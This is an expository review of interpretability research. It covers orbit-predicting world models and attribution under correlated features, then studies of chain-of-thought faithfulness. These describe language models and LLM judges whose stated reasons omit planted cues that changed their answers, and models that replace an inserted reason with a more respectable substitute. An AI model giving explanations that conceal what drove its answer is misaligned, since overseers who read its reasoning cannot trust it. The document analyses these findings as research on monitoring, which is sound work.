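A co-folding model can predict where a ligand sits without responding to the contacts that hold it there. Planetary motion raises the same problem in a simpler setting, because we know that a correct explanation should cite gravitational force. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A network that forecasts orbits accurately might be fitting curves, as Kepler did, or using the force that Newton described.

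*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which no recording of an orbit could show which of two laws produced it. A planet at distance r from the center accelerates inward at 1/r² under one law and at r under the other. Both accelerations equal 1 at r = 1, so a planet circling there at speed 1 follows the same path under either law. Releasing the planet from rest at r = 2 would distinguish the laws, because it would accelerate at 1/4 under the first and 2 under the second.

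Orbits of different sizes would also rule out the second law, which gives them all the same period. But they wouldn't rule out Kepler's method, because ellipses fit every orbit that Newton's law produces around a single star.

### Forecasts without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The model had 109 million parameters and received only coordinates, each rounded to one of 7,000 values. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

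They then trained the network further, or fine-tuned it, to predict the force on each planet. For the orbits of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. As a control, they gave the same labels to an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied its predictions from the two most similar labeled points. The oracle predicted the forces well, so the labels were sufficient for a system that used the right variables.

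### Fitting a formula to the predictions

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They then explained its predictions using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. The search could combine the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², and the search found this law in the oracle's predictions for all five samples. For the network, it returned these:

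| Sample | Fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set. Drawing different points doesn't change the function the network computes.

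More likely, no short formula fits the predictions well, and the search returns a different bad one each time. The second formula always gives about 0.54, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The results are good evidence that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, because the same search could find the law in data that did follow it. But the formulas are probably unfaithful explanations of what the network does instead.

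### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity in Newtonian mechanics. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to favor some rules over others when the data fit many. If a network relies on the physical state of a solar system, it should treat two situations with the same state alike, whatever new task it is learning. The probe works as follows:

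1. The researchers specify the state, here the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. They create 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different linear function of the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, the researchers measure how similar the predictions are across the copies.
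6. They repeat the measurement with an oracle that receives the state directly, and compare.

If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x by the copy trained on dataset D, the similarity in step 5 is:

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E_D[(m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²]

It is zero if every copy makes the same prediction for both inputs, and negative otherwise. Let I* be the same quantity for the oracle. The probe's result is the network's average similarity over all pairs for which the oracle's similarity lies between a and b:

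IB(a, b) = E[I(xᵢ, xⱼ) | a ≤ I*(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ b]

Plotted for a series of ranges, a network that extrapolates like the oracle gives a 45-degree line.

In a toy version, the state is only the planet's distance from its star. One planet has an elongated orbit, and its distance ranges from 1 to 3. Another has a circular orbit at a distance of 1. In half the tasks the output is the distance, and in the other half it is minus the distance. A network that uses the orbit's size as a surrogate, taking the midpoint of the nearest and farthest distances, would use 2 for the first planet everywhere in its orbit and 1 for the second.

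| Pair of inputs | Oracle | Network using orbit size |
|---|---|---|
| Two planets, both at distance 1 | 0 | −1 |
| First planet at distances 1 and 3 | −4 | 0 |

The network separates inputs that the oracle treats alike and groups inputs that the oracle separates. The real network's results were also far from the line, as it made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

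Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The results pointed to a specific surrogate, the set of legal next moves. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves, which is a natural shortcut for a network that only has to predict the next move.

The Othello results also show why a low score should be read cautiously. The trained transformer scored 0.62 out of 1 at telling different boards apart, while an untrained one scored 0.84. But when both learned to judge which color had more pieces, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Vafa and colleagues report that better probe scores generally went with better performance on such tasks, but this network had clearly learned something useful about the board in training that the probe did not detect.

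### Fine-tuning can erase what it is meant to measure

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a failure afterward might be the fault of the fine-tuning. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to test this. They froze the network and trained a linear probe, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. These are the results on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range:

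| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The network evidently contained much more information about force than fine-tuning revealed. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the internal signals for speed and distance but not the signal for mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That criticism applies to the test on our own solar system but not to the fitted formulas, because those were based on 9,000 systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

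Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In simulations of exploding stars, where the original networks forecast poorly, the frozen probe's error in predicting energy was 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network the task.

Vafa and colleagues point out a different weakness of linear probes. Several descriptions of the state may be readable from a network's internal values, and a probe doesn't show which one the network uses. The force law that Internò and colleagues report is also incomplete. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave 1/r² plus a leftover function of distance and star mass. They count this as recovering the inverse-square law, but Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses, and their formula does not.

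### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) changed the data format and the network instead. It traced part of the original failure to the rounded coordinates. A transformer treats the 7,000 rounded values as unrelated symbols and has to learn which ones are neighbors. Vafa and colleagues' network had learned this only roughly, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86.

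Liu and colleagues therefore supplied exact coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training to make the network robust to its own errors. They also varied how many past positions it received. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes for force and for the measurements that define an ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
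| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to predict orbits from their shape, as Kepler did, when it is given a long history, and from force, as Newton did, when it is given a short one. The network with the long history also made better forecasts, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one that represents force less precisely.

There is a simple reason why two positions lead to force. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's position r changes according to:

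r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the acceleration accounts for the rest. A network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration or something equivalent. The short history removes the main alternative to computing force, although Liu and colleagues present this restriction as a minimal assumption.

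Their simulated star also always had the same mass. If its mass varied, as in the original experiment, two positions would not be enough to determine the force, because a planet could occupy the same two positions near a light star or a heavy one. The study therefore recovers force as an internal quantity, but not the law that relates it to mass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network does not output Newton's equations, and that a probe finds only what someone already knows to look for.

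Other work gives partial answers. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) found that a network's internal frequencies scaled as orbit size *a* raised to the power −1.4991, almost exactly Kepler's −1.5. A physicist can derive the inverse-square law from this, since the acceleration in a circular orbit is proportional to the frequency squared times *a*, or *a*⁻². But the network could produce these frequencies without deriving the law.

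According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), the law can be recovered from a network built to represent bodies and the forces between pairs of them. Oh and Jin would object to this approach because the designers supplied much of the structure. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the rounded coordinates but also trained the network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts, but they warn that a better estimate of acceleration doesn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

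### Equally accurate networks with different attributions

In weather and climate data, the problem is often to find which places matter. Neighboring places have similar temperatures, so a network can use one in place of another with little loss of accuracy. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured the effect on attributions using artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map had 460 ocean cells, with correlations modeled on real records. The target was a sum of separate contributions from the cells:

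F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₆₀(x₄₆₀)

The correct attribution for cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ), which gives each cell an exact amount of credit, whereas the planted binding rules only identify which atoms belong in the attribution. Krell and colleagues tested nine increasing levels of correlation between cells, using between 1,000 and 1 million training maps. For each combination, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all.

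Suppose the temperatures of two neighboring cells each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the target equals the first cell's temperature, x₁. In the example below, both temperatures are 2 degrees above average.

| What the network computes | R² | Credit for cell 1 | Credit for cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.98 | 0 | 2 |

Each of the three attributions is faithful to its own network, but only the first identifies the cell that determines the target. In the loan example, by contrast, two versions of Shapley values divided the credit differently for the same model.

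Krell and colleagues compared the correct attributions with those from SHAP and from multiplying gradients by the input values. As correlation rose, average agreement did not fall, and with 1,000 training maps it improved at first. But the attributions varied much more, especially at the four highest levels of correlation. With 1 million maps, the networks learned nearly the right function, and their attributions stayed close to the correct ones at every level.

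To check whether the variation came from the explanation methods instead of the networks, Krell and colleagues replaced cells' values and measured how well the resulting changes in output matched the attributions. These faithfulness scores hardly changed as correlation rose, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

They also found that adding up the SHAP scores in a block of cells gave almost the same result as running SHAP on the block as one feature, and took this as further evidence that SHAP was accurate. This evidence is weaker because the two calculations must agree for any network that only adds up contributions from separate cells, and the target here has exactly that form.

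Grouping cells into two-by-two blocks brought the attributions much closer to the correct ones. In the toy example, the pair's total credit would be 2 in all three networks, but grouping would lose detail, as it did when the lender combined card and phone bills. Small blocks also can't combine distant regions whose temperatures vary together. The choice of groups can change the conclusion too. In earlier work on a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and co-authors found that explanations at different scales could describe the model in opposite ways.

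### What each test needs in advance

The orbit tests need a known law. Vafa and colleagues had to list the state variables before running the probe, which they acknowledge is a limitation for anyone trying to discover what a network uses. Krell and colleagues' test needs both the function that generated the data and networks accurate enough to closely copy that function. Nobody has this function for real sea temperatures.

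For real data, Krell and colleagues suggest training several networks and comparing their attributions. In their experiments, attributions that agreed across networks tended to be closer to the correct ones. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring because the networks may all rely on the same surrogate. For example, ten orbit networks with long histories would probably all rely on ellipses.

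## Language models that leave the deciding cue out of their reasons

Researchers can check the reasons that language models write for their answers by inserting a cue, a piece of text known to shift the model's answer, and seeing whether the reasons mention it. This test doesn't require a known physical law or a formula for the data.

Many current models write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is usually separate from the final answer that a user reads. Some developers hope to oversee models by reading the traces, which works only if the traces include whatever determined the answer.

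### The cue test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the test in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Count the cue as having moved the answer only if the answer changed and the new answer is the cued option.
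4. For the answers that moved, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The test needs a run without the cue because a model may choose the cued option anyway. Suppose a model picks that option on 40 of 100 questions when the cue is present and never mentions the cue. If it also picks that option on 35 of those 40 without the cue, only five answers changed. For the other 35, not mentioning the cue is no sign of a fault. For example, an early training version of the open model OLMo 3 gave the planted answer in 11% of its cued runs, only 4 percentage points more than without the cue.

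That figure comes from *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026). Its main tests used only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Models may be more likely to follow hints on questions they can't answer, which could inflate the results.

The cue may not be the reason an answer changes. Any extra sentence could change an uncertain answer, and some of those changes would favor the cued option by chance. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that the cued option accounted for 76% to 87% of all errors in their tests. Its share would be far lower if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, so most of those choices probably depended on the cue. A third run with an irrelevant sentence in place of the cue would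 be a better control, much like the random patches in the X-ray study.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased their prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of cue. According to Young, when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

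Young gave the same six kinds of cue to 12 open-weight models. The five text cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 70% of those cases. The rate was 79% when the suggested answer was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% when the model was told it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate. The rise since 2025 does not show that models have become more open about their reasons, because Young's cues were more explicit, the grading was more generous, and the online version of the model may have changed.

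In October 2026, Dhoot and colleagues reported results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their simple cue was a wrong answer planted in a block of data around the question. All eleven models gave that answer more often with the cue than without it, and often did not acknowledge the cue. Models varied greatly in how often they acknowledged cues, from 40% to 90% in Young's test. In Dhoot's test, models gave the planted answer without acknowledging the cue 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they gave it when there was no cue.

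Dhoot and colleagues also tried cues that take some work to decode. One gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3 and the options are numbered from A = 0. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the cue points to option C. For most models, the rate of choosing the cued answer without acknowledging the cue fell close to the rate of choosing that answer when no cue was given. Emmons and colleagues had found the same with Google's Gemini models in 2025. They argued that a model that can't do such a calculation in a single step has to write it down, where a reader can see it.

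The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that models are less inclined to use a cue when they have to work it out. Models also often wrote out the calculation when they could have solved it without writing anything, so necessity isn't the only reason they disclose a cue. If the argument is right, models are most likely to omit the cues that are easiest to use, such as a label naming a text's author.

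### Mentioning a cue and deciding to use it

An acknowledgment rate depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young graded the same traces in two ways. One method counted any trace that contained certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the cue. For the professor cue, the rate was 97% with the first method and 54% with the second.

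The gap arises because a trace can mention that a professor favors C without giving that as a reason, and then argue for C on other grounds. Dhoot and colleagues found many such traces in the finished version of OLMo 3. Among the answers they counted as following the cue without acknowledging it, 76% had reasoning that still named the planted data.

How often models appear to acknowledge the cue also depends on whether researchers read the reasoning or the final answer. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found a reference to the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. The prompt asked for a single option, so final answers may have omitted the cue simply because they were brief, and the gap is not enough to support Young's suggestion that models suppress the acknowledgment. Whatever the reason, a user who sees only the final answer misses any reference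 to the cue that appears only in the reasoning.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, use a stricter standard. They count a trace only if it states a decision to tailor the answer to the cue. Their cues reveal a person's preferences, such as whether the user is liberal or conservative in a scenario where a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a search the model seems to have made, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails.

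All 15 models tested stated such a decision less often when an identically worded cue came from a search result. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them state it more often.

These results may partly reflect how much the cues affected the answers. Across conditions, the answers matched the cued preference in 43% to 58% of cases. Every scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side of a given scenario would match half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the cue. Even so, some traces may not report a decision because the model made none, and this could be more common when the cue is buried in a search result.

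### Judges that prefer whatever is labeled new

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges to compare the work of other models. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether irrelevant labels affect the verdicts. They gave six models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. After each pair, they added labels to the prompt, for example that the first text was from 2025 and the second from 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

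The label swap replaces an uncued run. Both runs contain the same texts in the same order, so a preference for the better text or the first one affects them equally. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version with two models, reports the underlying rates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled new and 42% when labeled old, a shift of 30 points.

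The 2026 paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that change, but its tables report the difference between the two rates, which can be smaller. If 35 verdicts out of 100 move toward the new label and 5 move away from it, 40 have changed, but the tables would report a shift of 30. The reported shift is therefore the minimum share of verdicts that changed, and a shift near zero could result from many changes that cancel out.

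These are the shifts for creative writing, in percentage points. The last column gives the highest share of a judge's reasons that mentioned any one of the three kinds of label.

| Judge | New over old | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated author | Highest acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
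| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Calling a text new moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and none of its reasons mentioned the date. A shift this large could not be chance, although the smallest shifts could be, since the test used only 100 pairs.

Judges mentioned the labels more often on factual questions, but the labels still influenced them. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, and its verdicts shifted by 32 points. The 57% covers all its reasons, so it is unclear how often the judge mentioned the date when the label changed its verdict.

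The pattern reversed for labels giving the author's ethnicity. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. Gemma 3 mentioned them in 25% and had no net shift. Some individual verdicts may have moved in opposite directions, but there was no consistent preference that the mentions could explain.

The format of the test probably encouraged omissions. The judges had instructions to consider correctness and clarity, and to give a verdict followed by a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better. The paper calls these explanations chains of thought, but they can't have influenced the verdicts, because a language model writes its output in order. They are a fair test of what many users of automatic judges see, but a poor guide to models that reason before they decide.

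All six judges are old for late 2026. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B date from 2024, and the others came out by the summer of 2025. The tests by Gema and colleagues and by Dhoot and colleagues include much newer models, and still find models influenced by cues they don't acknowledge in their reasoning. But neither group asks a model to choose between two texts, so their tests don't show how much a label would influence a current judge.

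### Measured effects and implied effects

Planting a cue in a prompt can show whether a model leaves that cue out of its explanation, but not what it leaves out when the prompt is unaltered. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead edit information already in a question. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time.

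To apply this idea to many questions, Matton and colleagues have another language model list the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then calculate two numbers for each concept. The causal effect measures how much the edits change the model's answers:

CE = average over edits of KL(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original)

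KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and edited questions. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question.

In the nursing example, the chance of choosing the first applicant rises from 26% to 70%, and the chance of choosing the second falls from 74% to 30%. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42, while its implied effect is zero.

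Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man who have volunteered for a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven. The model has to say which of them is generally incompetent, or that this is undetermined. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", with these results:

| Concept | Causal effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
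| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on the answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had by far the largest effect. When Matton and colleagues removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. It had explained its original answer by citing the question's ambiguity, but the question was just as ambiguous without those references, so ambiguity can't be the whole reason for that answer. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model avoid judging people once a question mentions their social status.

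That policy may be sensible, but the explanation is misleading. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out a bias. On the same question, the model was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was rich as when he was poor, and its explanations did not cite wealth. Yet it had the highest faithfulness score of the three models on a set of 30 such questions, so the score is a poor guide to which explanations do the most harm. The ranking is also doubtful because the uncertainty ranges overlap so much.

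For a single question, the two columns of numbers are more informative than the correlation, which is fragile with only three concepts. The figures in the table give −0.5, but Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that includes data from the other questions, which changes the score to −0.34, with a range from −0.92 to 0.28. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a score of 0.45 on this question even though all three concepts had the same negligible effect of 0.03, which left almost nothing for the implied effects to correlate with.

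On a medical exam question about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited her vital signs and never her mental status on arrival. Removing her mental status had the largest effect on the answer, 0.32, while removing her vital signs had an effect of 0.07. A doctor would probably still consider vital signs a good reason.

The method depends on clean edits, but the language model that writes them sometimes makes mistakes. The method also changes only one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears twice in the question, just as deleting "broken" from the complaint leaves "refund" in place. Matton and colleagues suggest editing several concepts together. They used a small sample, and all three main models they tested are now out of date.

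### Reasoning that researchers inserted

In the studies so far, the cue is in the prompt, but Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put it in the model's own reasoning. They asked three models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included one particular item in each list, in this case Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, and let the model continue.

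Some of the inserted reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of human beings. The expected item appeared in over 99% of lists without an insertion and in 7% to 44% of lists with one, depending on the model and the type of reason. At least some of what a model writes in its reasoning therefore affects its answer.

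The researchers then prompted each model to explain why it had left the item out. On average, the explanations included the inserted reason 8% of the time when it was extreme and 40% of the time when it was plausible. The rest gave a substitute reason. One common explanation for leaving out Einstein was a preference for scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century, even though Einstein did too. Another was the aim of covering a range of fields.

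The inserted reason was usually the deciding one in both conditions, so the difference between 8% and 40% suggests that models are more likely to report a respectable reason. Here the surrogate appears in the explanation because it is easier to state. The results can be explained without any intention to deceive, although Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. Developers train models not to express hatred of people, and that training could be enough to keep the extreme reason out of a reply.

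The inserted text was evidently still available to the models at least some of the time when they answered the follow-up question, because one replied that its private reasoning had contained an emotional instruction to avoid Einstein. Chat software often removes old reasoning before the next turn, and if that happened here in other cases, the models would have had nothing to report.

The true rates of disclosure may be higher than reported. The grading was deliberately strict, counting a reply only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The 30,000 follow-up questions also seem to include cases in which the list had kept the expected item, which made the question meaningless. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of the runs with a plausible reason. If every disclosure came from the other 56%, its rate among those runs would be about 63% instead of the reported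 35%. For extreme reasons, the same correction raises its rate only from 5% to 7%.

The experiment is also odd because the model is supposed to admit to a sentence it didn't write. The model treated the instruction as its own decision when the researchers put it in the model's reasoning, but attributed the omission to the user when they put the same instruction in the user's message. This supports the design, although the evidence comes from a small case study.

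### What silence and mention can establish

An explanation that leaves out a cue that changed the answer is incomplete. The omission doesn't prove that the reasons it gives are surrogates, because the cue may have combined with them. Suppose a judge scores two answers. The first gets 3 points for accuracy, and the second gets 2 for clarity plus a bonus for being labeled new. The second wins, and the judge explains that it is clearer.

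| Bonus for "new" | Original verdict | Without the label | Without the clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Second wins, 4 to 3 | First wins, 3 to 2 | First wins, 3 to 2 |
| 4 points | Second wins, 6 to 3 | First wins, 3 to 2 | Second wins, 4 to 3 |

With a bonus of 2, the second answer wins only if it has the label and is clearer, so clarity is a real cause and the explanation is incomplete. The explanation is a proxy rationale when the bonus is 4, because the second answer would then win even if it were no clearer. A cue test gives the same result in both cases because it changes only the label. To tell them apart, testers must also edit the stated reason, as in the bake-sale question, where changing what the men were doing had almost no effect.

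Some of the judges' explanations must be partly false as well as incomplete. When swapping the labels reverses a verdict, the judge has called each of two unchanged texts better than the other. At least one of those claims about overall quality is wrong, even if the merit it cites is real. This happened with Claude 3 Haiku on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of creative texts.

The cue test can also miss an influence. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a cue may affect a model's answer without making it choose the cued option. Dhoot and colleagues planted data that included both an answer and a success rate of 73%. In some traces, OLMo 3 reasoned from the success rate and arrived at a different option, so a test that checks only for the planted answer would count those traces as unaffected.

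Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that it affected the model's answer, just as omitting it doesn't prove that it had no effect. The ethnicity labels appeared in many reasons without producing a consistent preference, and a model that mentions a professor in its trace may have reached the professor's answer independently. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared mentions of a cue with the cue's measured effect inside a model, but the result was inconclusive, with only about 30 traces.

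Even when a cue did matter, the sentence that mentions it may have had no effect on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each reasoning step by stopping the trace after it and letting the model finish 50 times from there. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. When they tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 100 accounts of moral conflicts, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step without a cue, compared with only 15% when a cue suggested that the writer of the account was not in the wrong.

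The cue usually determined the answer before the model began reasoning. The model gave the cued answer 95% of the time when the cue was present and 37% of the time when it was absent. A trace that mentions the cue can therefore be a correct report of what influenced the answer, even though the model would have given the same answer without writing the trace.

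## Claims about a model's internal features, tested against matched controls

A model's explanation may leave out the cue that changed its answer. The model may have produced a plausible explanation from the answer alone, or it may have used the cue while writing the explanation without naming it. The text would be the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by looking at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

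Researchers can train a probe on the activations, as in the orbit experiments, or use patching to copy activations from one run into another. A third common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that a person can name what each feature represents.

Claims based on these tools are explanations too, and they can credit a surrogate just as a heatmap can.

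### An expert who is always wrong

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave four small language models 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. A follow-up prompt asked the model why it had chosen that option.

| Model | Rise in the cued answer | Explanations crediting the expert |
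|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, or a few dozen words, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert mainly on questions where it hadn't followed the cue. On those questions, it was asked in the follow-up prompt to justify an answer it hadn't chosen.

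Eftekharizadeh compared two versions of each prompt to find out whether the models used the cue while explaining themselves. The expert named a different wrong option in each version, but the answer to be explained stayed the same. Eftekharizadeh then looked for three kinds of internal evidence and tested each against its own control.

### Components that matter for any text

One kind of evidence is component attribution, in which researchers disable or patch parts of the network one at a time and look for a small set that accounts for most of an effect. Early work tested this with a different cue and 35 questions. In the run that produces the answer, 24 of 476 components reproduced 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind in the same layers. In the run that produces the explanation, the top 24 did 2.42 times as well as random ones.

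A component that helps produce fluent text in general will affect the output whatever the cue, so that result does not by itself show that those components carry the cue into the explanation. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

This failure reflects the measurement more than the model. The answer run demonstrably uses the cue, yet its ratio dropped from 2.85 to 1.28 when the same method scored its whole text instead of one position.

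### Activations copied between runs

Transport is stronger evidence. To test for it, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answer run into the explanation run and measured how the probabilities of the explanation's first word changed. Copying produced about a fifth (0.194) of the change that results from rewriting the prompt so that the expert names the other option.

Any foreign activations might disturb the explanation, though. As a control, the study copied activations from a run in which the expert had named the other option, and the change was 0.189. The two results separate into a general part and a part that depends on the cue:

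General effect = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.192

Cue-specific effect = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Almost all of the effect was general, because the prompts differed in length and activations from the cue's words ended up on unrelated words. Eftekharizadeh fixed this by using a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert reached no conclusion. The cue-specific effect was then −0.001. The general effect was still clearly nonzero according to the paper's main text, but the appendix gives it as −0.005, with a confidence interval that includes zero. When the expert recommended an option that didn't exist, the general effect was ten times as large, again with no cue-specific part.

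These tests used 40 questions and one model. They rule out a large cue-specific effect, but not one about 2% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third kind of evidence is recoverability, which means that a probe or something similar can read the cue from the activations. The activations at one position in the text are a list of a few thousand numbers, and a particular direction in that space might represent the expert naming C instead of A. Eftekharizadeh looked for such directions by assuming that:

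activations = effect of the question + effect of the named option + remainder

Running a question twice with different options and subtracting the activations cancels the effect of the question and leaves the difference between the two option effects. On new questions, the fitted option effects predicted these differences with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 in all four models. The activations therefore contain the expert's choice in an easily readable form. This is unsurprising because the chosen layers were very early, where activations still closely reflect the words of the prompt.

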